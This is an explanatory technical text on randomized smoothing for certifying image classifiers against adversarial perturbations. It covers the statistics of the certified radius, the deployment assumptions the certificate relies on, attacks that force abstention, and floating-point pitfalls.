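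This test needs no correction for the number of labels, even though the votes themselves decide which two labels it compares and, with 1,000 classes, many wrong labels could get a high count by chance. Hung and Fithian (2016) proved this in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*. Their example is an opinion poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump had 276 votes, Ted Cruz had 214 and eleven other answers shared the rest. The p-value for 276 against 214 is 0.006, which is low enough to declare a leader at the 5% level usual in polling, although PREDICT would abstain on the same counts at $\alpha=0.001$.

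If a wrong label leads the count, it passes the test with probability at most $\alpha$. This probability is highest when the wrong label is exactly as probable as the true top label. In that case, given the two labels' combined count, the wrong label's count is distributed like the number of heads in that many fair coin flips. Knowing that the wrong label leads rules out half of the possible outcomes, which doubles the probability of any particular large lead, but the two-sided p-value already includes that doubling. Extra labels do not add to the error because only one label can lead in a vote. A lead that is large enough against the runner-up is also large enough against every other label, because none of them has more votes than the runner-up.

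PREDICT therefore returns a label other than $g(x)$ with probability at most $\alpha$. However, Sood (2024) showed in *Selective inference is easier with p-values* that one step in this argument, the bound for a wrong leading label, can fail when several labels can tie for first place. Such ties are rare in large votes.

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on 500 ImageNet images with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$:

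| Noisy copies per image | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

"Correct" here means the answer matched the image's true label. The answers almost never differed from the label of $g$, which Cohen and colleagues took to be the most frequent label over 100,000 copies. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 produced answers for another 11% of the images, made up of 4% that $g$ labels correctly and 7% that it mislabels. Most of the abstentions at $n=100$ were therefore on images that $g$ mislabels, so the small vote lost little accuracy. These rates are for ordinary images. An attacker can push the votes close to a tie and make abstention much more common.

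### CERTIFY: a label and a radius

CERTIFY has to name the top label and also bound its probability from below. It does so in four steps:

1. Draw a small number $n_0$ of noisy copies, run $f$ on them and take the most frequent label as a guess, $\hat A$.
2. Draw $n$ fresh noisy copies and count how many of them $f$ labels $\hat A$. Call this count $k$.
3. From $k$, $n$ and $\alpha$, compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$. This number is at or below the true probability of $\hat A$ in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of all possible samples.
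4. If $\underline{p_A}>\tfrac12$, return $\hat A$ and the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise, abstain.

In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used $n_0=100$, $n=100{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$. The last step applies Theorem 1 with $\underline{p_A}$ in place of $p_A$ and $1-\underline{p_A}$ in place of $p_B$. If the lower bound is at or below the true probability $p_A$, the theorem guarantees the returned radius. A false certificate can therefore arise only when the bound exceeds $p_A$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

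The guess and the estimate need separate samples because the leading label's share of a vote tends to overestimate its true probability. Suppose that $f$ returns $A$ and $B$ equally often. If the certifier names $A$ in advance, the lower bound for $A$ exceeds one half with probability at most $\alpha$. If it instead picks whichever label leads the count, an unusually high count for either label produces a false certificate, and the risk can reach $2\alpha$. When the second step uses fresh copies, the chance variation that made $\hat A$ the guess does not affect $k$.

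A wrong guess makes CERTIFY abstain but does not weaken the guarantee. If the true shares are 60% and 40%, a vote over 100 copies gives the wrong label about 2% of the time. That label then gets about 40% of the votes from the fresh copies, so the lower bound on its share stays below one half and CERTIFY abstains. Cohen and colleagues found that one label usually dominates the vote, in which case 100 copies are almost certain to identify it.

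### The lower bound on the top label's share

For the third step, Cohen and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\ge k\right)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

If the true probability were smaller than this value, a count of $k$ or more would occur with probability less than $\alpha$, so the bound excludes all smaller values. The left-hand side increases with $p$, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval.

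With $\sigma=0.25$, $\alpha=0.001$ and 90,000 of 100,000 votes for $A$, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.897, slightly below the observed share of 0.9. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.897)\approx1.265$, CERTIFY returns a radius of $0.25\times1.265\approx0.316$. If $p_A$ were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be almost the same, about 0.320.

Now suppose that $A$ gets 90 votes out of 100. If $p$ were 0.80, the chance of 90 or more votes would be 0.0057, which is above $\alpha$, so we cannot rule out 0.80. If $p$ were 0.75, the chance would be only 0.00014. The two sides of the equation match at $p\approx0.775$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is about 0.76, and the radius is 0.19. The larger sample has the same 90% share of votes for $A$ but certifies a radius about two-thirds longer.

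| Votes for $A$ | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Radius at $\sigma=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.775 | 0.19 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.28 |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.31 |
| 90,000 of 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 |

At this vote share, most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand copies.

A common shortcut is to treat the binomial count as Gaussian and subtract 3.09 standard errors from the observed share. For 90 votes out of 100, this gives a bound of 0.807 instead of 0.775 and a radius of 0.22 instead of 0.19, which is larger than the sample supports. For 100 votes out of 100, the estimated standard error is zero, so the bound is exactly 1 and the radius is infinite. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) cites this risk of overestimation, at extreme probabilities and in small samples, as the reason for using exact intervals.

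### What setting $p_B=1-p_A$ gives away

CERTIFY assumes the worst case, in which every vote not certain to be for $A$ goes to a single rival, so it never estimates the runner-up's probability. Cohen and colleagues justified this by observing that, in practice, one runner-up usually takes most of the remaining votes. With only two labels, the assumption does not reduce the certified radius.

The assumption weakens the certificate more when the remaining votes are spread out. CERTIFY always abstains when the classifier returns $A$ on less than half of the noise, even if no rival comes close. In the example with 300 votes for $A$ and 200 for $B$, PREDICT returns $A$ with confidence but CERTIFY abstains. When $A$'s share is above one half, the assumption shortens the radius, by about an eighth in the earlier example with a 5% limit on every rival.

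Bounding each rival separately uses up part of the failure probability $\alpha$. The true runner-up isn't known in advance, so the certifier needs an upper bound for every rival as well as a lower bound for $A$. The simplest valid method, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\alpha$ equally among all the labels. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha=0.001$, each bound may fail with probability at most one in a million. Delattre and colleagues point out that some earlier work divided $\alpha$ by two, as if the top two labels were known beforehand, and give a counterexample in which the resulting guarantee fails.

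Their own remedy is to group the labels. The method uses a first set of copies to pick out the leader and the runner-up, and puts all the other labels into one combined class. If the combined class has more votes than the runner-up, the method takes labels out one by one and treats them separately. It then computes the bounds from a second set of copies, and $\alpha$ has to cover only the few remaining groups. An upper bound on the combined class is also an upper bound on every label in it.

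The table shows the radius at $\sigma=0.25$ when $A$ gets 90% of the vote, $B$ gets 5%, and the other 998 classes share the remaining 5%.

| Method | 100 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| $p_B=1-p_A$, as in CERTIFY | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Separate bounds for all 1,000 labels | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Separate bounds for $A$, $B$ and all others combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

With a large sample, even dividing $\alpha$ by a thousand reduces the radius only slightly, and bounding $B$ separately clearly gives a larger radius overall. With a small sample, the division reduces the radius more than the separate bound increases it, unless the certifier groups the labels first. When Delattre and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet with 10,000 copies per image, it typically produced three to five groups. CERTIFY's assumption therefore yields a somewhat smaller radius than necessary, but it is simple and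 safe. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes it as common in the literature.

### The largest radius a sample can certify

Suppose that $f$ returns $A$ on every noisy copy. The true $p_A$ might be 1, in which case the true radius is infinite, but a finite sample cannot prove it. With $k=n$, the sum in the Clopper–Pearson equation has a single term, so the equation becomes $p^n=\alpha$ and the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. No other count gives a higher bound. Every radius that CERTIFY returns therefore satisfies

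$$R\le\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

For $\alpha=0.001$, the caps are:

| Copies $n$ | Bound after a unanimous vote | Largest radius | At $\sigma=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | $1.50\sigma$ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | $2.46\sigma$ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | $3.81\sigma$ | 0.95 |

Ten times as many copies bring the bound about ten times closer to 1, but $\Phi^{-1}$ of the bound, and therefore the radius, increases by less each time. Reaching $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and reaching $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million. A single dissenting vote lowers the largest radius from $1.50\sigma$ to $1.35\sigma$ with 100 copies, but only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.74\sigma$ with 100,000.

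This cap explains the shape of the usual plot of certified accuracy against radius, which falls gradually and then drops straight to zero. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.25$, Cohen and colleagues certified 42% of images at radius 0.5, 25% at 0.75 and none at 1.0, which is above the cap of 0.95 for that noise level. Many images have a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote, so their certified radii are close to the cap and the curve drops sharply there. The drop comes from the sample size, and the smoothed classifier may well be stable at much larger radii.

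ImageNet shows the same pattern at $\sigma=0.5$, where the cap is 1.91. Certified accuracy was 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at 2.0. One summary table in the same paper lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 under $\sigma=0.5$, which is impossible because that radius exceeds the cap. The detailed results list that 19% under $\sigma=1$, where the cap is 3.81. Doubling the noise doubles the cap but lowers accuracy. The smoothed classifier labelled 44% of ImageNet images correctly at $\sigma=1$, compared with 57% at $\sigma=0.5$.

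Part of the cap comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound itself, which is more cautious than $\alpha$ requires. A count out of $n$ has only $n+1$ possible values, so there are only $n+1$ possible bounds, and for most values of $p_A$ the true failure rate is below $\alpha$. When $p_A$ is above $\alpha^{1/n}$, the bound can never be too high, and the failure rate is zero. Voráček removes this slack by adding a random number $W$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and solving

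$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)>k\right)+W\,\mathbb{P}\left(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)=k\right)=\alpha.$$

The randomized bound is never lower than the ordinary one, and its failure rate is exactly $\alpha$. Voráček proved that no other valid bound is better at excluding values below the true $p_A$. The gain is largest when the vote is nearly unanimous, but it is usually modest. At $W=0.5$, a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies a radius of $3.84\sigma$ instead of $3.81\sigma$. When $W$ is at most $\alpha$, which happens once in a thousand draws at $\alpha=0.001$, a unanimous vote gives a bound of 1 and an infinite radius. The overall failure rate is still $\alpha$, but such a certificate is hard to believe.

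### What the failure probability covers

The failure probability $\alpha$ refers only to the random draw of the noise. For any fixed input and any fixed $f$, CERTIFY issues a false certificate with probability at most $\alpha$, regardless of how typical the input is or how the model was trained. This does not bound the probability that the label is wrong.

The guarantee applies to one query at a time. At $\alpha=0.001$, a certifier that handles 1,000 inputs may issue one false certificate on average, and the chance of at least one can be as high as 63%. Dividing $\alpha$ by 10,000 gives 99.9% confidence that 10,000 certificates are all valid, and it shrinks the radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies per input, the largest possible radius falls from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.60\sigma$. In the example with 90,000 votes, reducing $\alpha$ by a factor of 1,000 changes the radius only from 0.316 to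 0.314. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to $\alpha$.

Repeated attempts on the same input also invalidate the guarantee. If the two leading labels are exactly tied, each run of CERTIFY has a chance of up to $\alpha$ of returning a false certificate, so rerunning it until it stops abstaining will eventually produce one. For the same reason, the guarantee fails if the certifier draws more copies at the same $\alpha$ because the count from the first 100,000 gave a radius slightly too short. Voráček describes $\alpha$ as a budget that a single test uses up completely. Some procedures choose the number of copies during sampling, but they have to divide $\alpha$ among all the points at which they might stop.

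$\alpha$ is also not the probability that an issued certificate is wrong. With two tied labels, CERTIFY abstains at least 99.9% of the time at $\alpha=0.001$, but every certificate it does issue for that input is false. The fraction of issued certificates that are false therefore depends on the mix of inputs, though in practice it is likely to be well below $\alpha$. A bound that is slightly too high makes the certificate false only if the label of $g$ changes within the stated radius, and the true radius is often much larger than the one the formula gives.

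The same uncertainty carries over to certified accuracy on a test set, because researchers count the certificates that CERTIFY returned, and a few of those may be false. Cohen and colleagues call the result "approximate" certified accuracy and derive a correction. Let $\hat a$ be the share of the $m$ test inputs that CERTIFY labelled correctly with a radius above $r$. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over the sampling, the true certified accuracy at radius $r$ is at least

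$$\frac{\hat a-\alpha-e}{1-\alpha},\qquad\text{where}\quad e=\frac{L}{3m}+\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m}}\quad\text{and}\quad L=\ln\frac{1}{\rho}.$$

The term $e$ allows for an unlucky run of false certificates. On the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues used, with $\alpha$ and $\rho$ both at 0.001, the correction lowers a reported 49% to about 48%. Cohen and colleagues considered the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected figures. The choice of images adds more uncertainty than this, since 49% measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points as an estimate for all of ImageNet.

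## What a deployed model must do for the certificate to hold

CERTIFY's guarantee depends on assumptions about how the operator runs the system that cannot be checked from the label counts: which answer users receive, where the noise enters, whether $f$ stays the same between queries, and what the attacker knows. If any of these assumptions fails, the stated radius may be wrong even if every calculation was correct.

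### The answer has to be the vote

The certificate covers $g$, not $f$, and an operator can lose it without noticing by adding a fallback to $f$. Suppose a system returns $f(x)$ whenever PREDICT abstains. An attacker can then look for a perturbation that makes the vote close enough that PREDICT abstains and also changes $f$'s label, so the user receives the wrong answer from $f$. Refusing to answer or passing the input to a human reviewer avoids this problem.

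The vote must also include PREDICT's abstention test. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, point out that the certified classifier $g$ does not exist in practice. The deployed system takes a vote over $n$ random copies of the input, so it can give different answers to the same input, and it matches $g$ only in the limit of infinite $n$. Suppose a perturbation inside the certified radius lowers $A$'s share to 51% and leaves a single rival with 49%. The label of $g$ is still $A$, but the rival wins about 38% of votes over 100 copies. In those cases, a system that returns the plain majority gives a wrong answer even though the certificate is correct. PREDICT abstains on nearly all of these votes and returns the rival with probability at most $\alpha$.

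The vote may use fewer noisy copies than the certificate did, because $g$ depends on $f$ and $\sigma$ but not on the number of copies $n$. An operator can certify an input with 100,000 copies and later answer queries near it with 100. With $\alpha=0.001$ for both steps, a given answer inside the stated radius is wrong with probability at most 0.2%, with a false certificate and an error in the vote each contributing at most 0.1%.

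### The same noise, added in the same place

The deployed vote must use the same noise distribution as the certifier, because a different $\sigma$ defines a different smoothed classifier. For example, suppose $f$ has one input coordinate and returns $A$ between −1 and 1 and $B$ everywhere else. At $x=0$, $A$ gets 95% of the vote when $\sigma=0.5$ but only 38% when $\sigma=2$, so the label of $g$ changes from $A$ to $B$. For the same reason, the theorem does not apply if the operator chooses $\sigma$ separately for each input. If a rule picked $\sigma=0.5$ at $x=0$ and $\sigma=2$ at a point very close to it, a tiny perturbation could change the label.

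The certified radius is in the same units as the input that receives the noise. Most image classifiers first standardise the image by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. Cohen and colleagues added the noise to the original image and made standardisation the first layer of $f$, so most of their radii are in the original pixel units. If an operator adds the noise after standardising, the radius is in standardised units. The channel standard deviations of CIFAR-10 are about 0.2, so standardising makes every perturbation about five times larger. A radius of 0.64 in standardised units covers a change of only about 0.13 to the original image.

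Shrinking an image has the opposite effect. If the system halves the resolution by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels, a perturbation of the full-size image loses at least half its ℓ2 length. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that a smoothed classifier for small images can be turned into one for full-size images with twice the certified radius.

Both conversions rely on knowing how much the first step can enlarge a perturbation. If the first step is a neural network that turns the image into a list of features, and the system adds noise to those features, a tiny change to the image may change the features a lot. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, note that a certificate for the image then needs a verified bound on the change in the features. Steps after the noise need no such bound, as long as they follow the same rule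 for every input. For example, an operator can clip noisy pixel values to the range 0 to 1, because the clipping counts as part of $f$.

### The classifier must not depend on earlier queries

The proof requires $f$ to follow the same rule at $x$ and at $x+\delta$, and the binomial count requires the answers within one vote to be independent. A random $f$ can meet both requirements, but an $f$ whose answers depend on earlier inputs or outputs may not. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns 0 for the first million calls and 1 afterwards. With its usual settings, CERTIFY makes 100,100 calls per input, so it could certify nine inputs in a row, each with a unanimous vote for label 0 and the largest possible radius, $3.81\sigma$. All nine certificates are false after the millionth call, because the classifier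 then returns 1 for every input.

A model behind an API can change over time or respond differently depending on earlier queries. When the provider replaces the model with a new version, the old certificates apply to a classifier that is no longer running, so the operator has to certify again. A model that learns from incoming queries, or keeps a memory of the session, may change while the votes for a single input are still being collected. An attacker could also send queries to change it on purpose.

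Caching answers for reuse is harmless if $f$ is deterministic and the cache matches only identical inputs. A cache that reuses answers for similar inputs can make the certificate wrong. Suppose that $f$ labels 55% of the noisy copies $A$ and 45% $B$, and that the cache treats all the copies as one query. Every copy then gets the first copy's label. In 45% of runs, CERTIFY gets a unanimous vote for $B$ and certifies the wrong label at radius $3.81\sigma$, although its nominal failure probability is 0.1%.

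No amount of querying can rule out a change in the model's behaviour, because the change could come right after the last test query. The certifier therefore needs an assurance from the provider, for example that the model version is fixed and that adaptation and approximate caching are switched off. Label-only access is enough to calculate a certificate, but the certifier has to trust that assurance.

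### The attacker must not know the noise in advance

The attacker may know everything about $f$. Under the usual assumption, stated in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), the attacker chooses a perturbation without knowing the noise that the system will add, and the system draws fresh noise for every query. The operator therefore does not need to keep one random seed secret forever.

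If the attacker can predict the noise, $\alpha$ no longer limits the risk. For any one perturbed input inside the true radius, PREDICT returns a wrong label for at most 0.1% of noise draws at $\alpha=0.001$. An attacker who knows the next draw can run the vote offline on a million perturbed inputs and submit one that gets a wrong label. The 0.1% limit allows about a thousand such inputs. The same problem arises when a system reuses one set of noise vectors for all queries and the attacker learns them. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes how an attacker with access to the random number generator can also raise or lower the certified radius.

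### Certifying an input that may already be perturbed

Researchers usually compute certificates on clean test images, but a deployed system receives inputs that an attacker may already have changed. The certificate is still useful because distance is symmetric. Suppose the attacker can move an input by less than $r$, and the received input $\tilde x$ has a certified radius of at least $r$. The clean input $x$ then lies inside the certified ball around $\tilde x$, so $g(x)=g(\tilde x)$. This proves that the attack did not change the label, without requiring access to the clean input.

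Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard use of a certificate as accepting the prediction if the received input is certified at radius $r$ and abstaining otherwise. They also point out that some changes are not symmetric. If an attacker can insert words into a text, recovering the clean text requires deleting words, so the certificate at the received text has to cover deletions.

An attacker can still make the check fail. With the two-label formula, moving the input by $\delta$ can lower the radius by as much as $\|\delta\|$. An input with a radius of 0.64 may have a radius of only 0.24 after a perturbation of size 0.4. A system that requires a radius of 0.4 would then reject it, although the label of $g$ has not changed. Ignoring sampling error, an input is sure to pass under attack only if its clean radius is at least 0.8, twice the attacker's limit. Certified accuracy at radius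 0.4 on clean images can therefore overstate the share of attacked inputs that the system will accept.

### Failure probability over many queries

$\alpha$ limits the chance of a wrong answer on each call separately, so an attacker can raise the overall chance by resubmitting a perturbed input that leaves the top two labels almost tied. At $\alpha=0.001$, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 5,000 submissions can be as high as 99.3%. The risk falls quickly as $A$'s lead grows. If $A$ has 60% of the vote and a rival has 40%, the rival has less than a one in ten million chance of getting the 67 votes out of 100 that PREDICT requires.

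Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of queries works only if the operator knows that number in advance. Otherwise, the $k$-th query can use $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, because these amounts never add up to more than $\alpha$, however long the system runs. By the millionth query, the allowance is about $10^{-15}$, which reduces the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.39\sigma$. The effect is larger with fewer copies. With 100 copies, PREDICT needs 89 votes for the top label instead of 67.

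### Attacks that force the system to abstain

Cohen and colleagues describe an attack that works inside the certified radius. The attacker chooses a perturbation that leaves $A$ with just over half of the vote and one other label with just under half. The label of $g$ does not change, so the certificate is correct, but PREDICT abstains because it cannot determine which label leads.

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) reports an attack on a classifier that identifies a radio signal's modulation, the scheme that encodes its data. The attack made the classifier mistake QAM64 for QAM16. In a vote over 20 noisy copies of the signal, 14 had the correct label and 6 had the attacker's. The p-value was 0.115, too high for the 95% confidence level, so the system abstained. Smoothing prevented a wrong answer, but the user got no answer.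 Abstaining may be a minor nuisance in a spam filter but as bad as an error in a system that has to act within a second. Attacks that cause abstention are usually called availability attacks, as in the title of *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021).

In the running example with $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and a radius of 0.64, a perturbation of size 0.6 can lower $A$'s share to about 53%. PREDICT at $\alpha=0.001$ then abstains more than 99% of the time with 100 copies and about 90% of the time with 1,000. With 10,000 copies it almost always answers, but the attacker can move closer to the edge of the certified ball and bring $A$'s share closer to 50%.

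Cohen and colleagues suggested answering this attack with a certificate that guarantees a margin as well as a label. With two labels, it follows directly from the bound on $A$'s share at $x+\delta$. To keep that share at or above some level $q>\tfrac12$, the perturbation must satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

The operator chooses $q$ high enough that PREDICT almost always returns $A$. The table shows the result for the running example if PREDICT must return $A$ with at least 99% probability.

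| Copies per vote | Votes needed for an answer | Required share $q$ | Radius with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 77% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 59% | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 53% | 0.61 |

With 100 copies per vote, no other label can replace $A$ within a radius of 0.64, but the system is sure to keep answering only within a radius of 0.28. Using more copies brings the two radii closer together but requires more computation for every query.

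### Rejecting noisy copies before the vote

Some systems discard noisy copies before they count the labels, for instance because $f$ has low confidence in them. A certifier with label-only access may also lose copies when an API refuses to process some of the noisy images. Khilji and colleagues showed that computing the shares from only the remaining copies and putting them into the radius formula can give a false result.

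In their opening example, a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies, and one label gets a 0.9 share of the remaining votes. The probability that a copy is both kept and given that label is only 0.09. The Neyman–Pearson argument limits how fast this joint probability can change as the input moves. The 0.9 share is the joint probability divided by the probability that a copy is kept, which also changes as the input moves.

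Computing the radius from the ratio can make it too large, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let $\sigma=1$, and suppose the filter keeps only copies below −1, which get label 0, and copies above 1, which get label 1. At $x=-0.1$, 18.4% of the copies are kept with label 0 and 13.6% with label 1, so label 0 has 57.6% of the kept votes. The formula then gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, however, the winning label changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The input 0.01 has label 1, although it is well inside the claimed radius.

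The correction is to use the joint probabilities. Let $s_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy is kept and labelled $A$, and let $s_B$ be the largest such probability for any rival. The certified radius is then

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_A)-\Phi^{-1}(s_B)\right).$$

The proof treats "rejected" as an extra label that $f$ can return but that can never win. The bounds on the votes for $A$ and for a rival at $x+\delta$ then hold as before. Dividing both by the probability that a sample is kept at $x+\delta$ does not change which is larger. In the one-dimensional case, the formula gives exactly 0.1. In the opening example, if all the other kept votes go to one rival, it gives $0.49\sigma$ instead of $1.28\sigma$.

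To estimate these probabilities, the certifier picks a leading label from a first batch, draws a fresh batch of $N$ copies and divides every count by $N$, which includes the rejected copies. Khilji and colleagues compute two upper bounds on the strongest rival, one from the rivals' own counts and the other from the combined count of copies that were rejected or labelled $A$. The certifier may use the smaller bound if $\alpha$ covers both of them and the lower bound on $s_A$. Their method needs no extra model queries and leaves the system's answers unchanged. It assumes that $N$ is fixed in advance, so a certifier who samples until a set number of copies has passed the filter needs a different confidence calculation.

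The error occurred in the released software for AuditVotes, a 2026 method developed mainly for classifiers of graph data. Its image version keeps a noisy copy only if the network's highest class probability exceeds 0.9. Khilji and colleagues reran its trained CIFAR-10 network at $\sigma=0.25$, with 10,000 copies per image, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,021 images in the same ten classes. On average, the filter kept 49% of the copies on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-10.1.

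| Correct with a stated radius above 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, shares of kept copies (unsound) | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Filter, joint probabilities | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| No filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

The lower figures in the second row could reflect a cautious joint method rather than false certificates in the first row, so Khilji and colleagues searched for label changes near 128 CIFAR-10.1 images chosen without looking at the model's outputs. They found 12 inside the claimed radii and confirmed each one with 250,000 fresh copies at both the original and the perturbed image. In one case, the claimed radius was at least 0.474. The original label led by 95 percentage points among the kept copies at the original image, but a different label led by 24 points at a distance of 0.467. The number of cases found depends on the strength of the search, so it does not measure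 how common such errors are.

Filtering copies by confidence did not help once the certificates were sound. Khilji and colleagues compared nine confidence thresholds and got the best certified accuracy by keeping every copy, although a network trained differently might gain from filtering.

The ordinary formula holds with uncorrected shares if the set of points the filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A filter that keeps copies whose average brightness lies in a fixed range has a convex kept set, but a confidence filter on a neural network generally does not. For arbitrary filters, the shares of kept votes alone guarantee nothing, because for any share between one half and 1 there is a filter that puts the label boundary as close to $x$ as one likes.

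### Settings for large certificates and settings that stop attacks

An operator who meets all of these conditions still has to choose $\sigma$ and $n$. Large certificates call for a high $\sigma$ and many copies, but Maho and colleagues found in tests that these choices did not give the best protection against practical attacks.

The experiments used three black-box attacks that rely only on the returned label, RayS, SurFree and HSJA, against ImageNet classifiers on 200 images. Each attack had up to 2,000 queries to find the smallest perturbation that changed the label. The base classifier was ResNet-50, a standard image network. Smoothing reduced accuracy by 3% at $\sigma=0.05$ and by 12% at $\sigma=0.15$. A version trained on noisy images lost about 12% at $\sigma=0.25$ and had larger certified radii.

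The perturbations the attacks found were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Raising $\sigma$ lowered accuracy but did little to make the attacks harder. The noise-trained network at $\sigma=0.25$ resisted them about as well as the ordinary network at $\sigma=0.15$, and against RayS it did worse than the unsmoothed ordinary network. Using fewer copies per vote gave better protection against all three attacks.

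Maho and colleagues attribute the last result to how the attacks work. All three locate the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly labelled and a mislabelled image. A small vote gives random answers near the boundary, which lead the search to the wrong place. This affects HSJA most, because it estimates the boundary's direction from the point the search returns, and RayS least, because it depends less on the search.

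The factor of 30 does not measure how loose the certificates are, because the perturbation that a black-box attack finds with 2,000 queries may be far longer than the shortest one that works. On a different network, the gradient attack of Cohen and colleagues changed the label within twice the certified radius for about half of the images. The black-box experiments do show that certified radii are a poor guide to how well a system resists this kind of attack.

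A later paper, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), compared ordinary smoothing with a version that used the same noise vectors for every prediction. Under projected gradient descent, the two versions had the same accuracy with about five or more noisy copies, so the measured protection came from combining several votes rather than from unpredictable noise. This result is consistent with the explanation by Maho and colleagues, which concerns attacks that search with labels alone, but it suggests that the benefit of random answers depends on the attacker's method. Training on noise may also help more than Maho and colleagues' results imply. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that such training significantly weakened a newer black-box attack on CIFAR-10, especially when the training noise matched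 the attack's noise.

The operator can partly avoid the conflict over the number of copies by certifying with 100,000 copies and serving answers with 100, although an attacker can force abstention more easily when the vote uses fewer copies. The conflict over $\sigma$ remains, because certification and serving must use the same noise. At $\sigma=0.05$, even a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only 0.19.

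## Rounding errors and faulty random numbers

Theorem 1 relies on the heavy overlap between the noise around $x$ and the noise around $x+\delta$. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers and true Gaussian noise, but computers round every noisy value to a limited number of digits and generate the noise with a deterministic program. Voráček and Hein showed that rounding alone can make CERTIFY issue badly wrong certificates, although they saw no sign of the problem in ordinary image classifiers.

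### How rounding separates two nearby images

Computers store floating-point numbers in scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. To add two such numbers, the computer shifts the one with the lower exponent to the scale of the other, adds them, and rounds the sum to the nearest number the format can hold. The numbers it can hold are close together near zero and further apart elsewhere.

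Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding noise of −0.995 to 1.50 gives 0.505. Getting 0.505 from 1.51 would require noise of −1.005, which has four digits. The nearest values available, −1.00 and −1.01, give 0.51 and 0.50. So 0.505 can be a noisy copy of 1.50 but not of 1.51.

Such mismatches are rare for a single pixel value. With $\sigma=1$, Voráček and Hein found that for any value of at least 5/255, there is another value at most two brightness levels away that could not have produced at least about 1% of the first value's noisy copies. But an image has thousands of values, and one mismatch is enough to tell two images apart. If half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values are that bright, there is a second image that differs from it by at most two levels per value and shares almost none of its noisy copies. The probability that a random noisy copy of the first image could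 also have come from the second is at most $0.99^{1536}$, or about 2 in 10 million. Among 100,000 noisy copies, the chance that any could have come from both images is at most about 2%.

The ℓ2 distance between these images is at most 0.31, so with exact arithmetic the two noise distributions would overlap by at least 88%, but on the computer they are almost disjoint. Without assumptions about $f$, the votes at one image therefore carry almost no information about the votes at the other.

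### A false certificate in one dimension

Voráček and Hein's simplest counterexample has one input coordinate. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from $x$, adds it back, and returns label 1 if the result equals $x$ exactly and label 0 otherwise. It would return 1 everywhere in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic it roughly tests whether $x$ could be a noisy copy of 210/255.

They set $\sigma=0.5$ and drew 100,000 noisy copies. At $x=210/255$, practically every copy got label 1. A simple lower bound on that share gave a certified radius of 1.26, and the less cautious Clopper–Pearson bound would give 1.9. At $x=0$, the noisy copies are just the noise, which includes many finely spaced numbers that the computer can't reach by adding noise to 210/255. Only 46% of these copies got label 1, so the smoothed label there is 0. The two points are 0.82 apart, well within the certified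 radius. Sampling error can't explain the result, because the standard error of the 46% is less than 0.2 percentage points.

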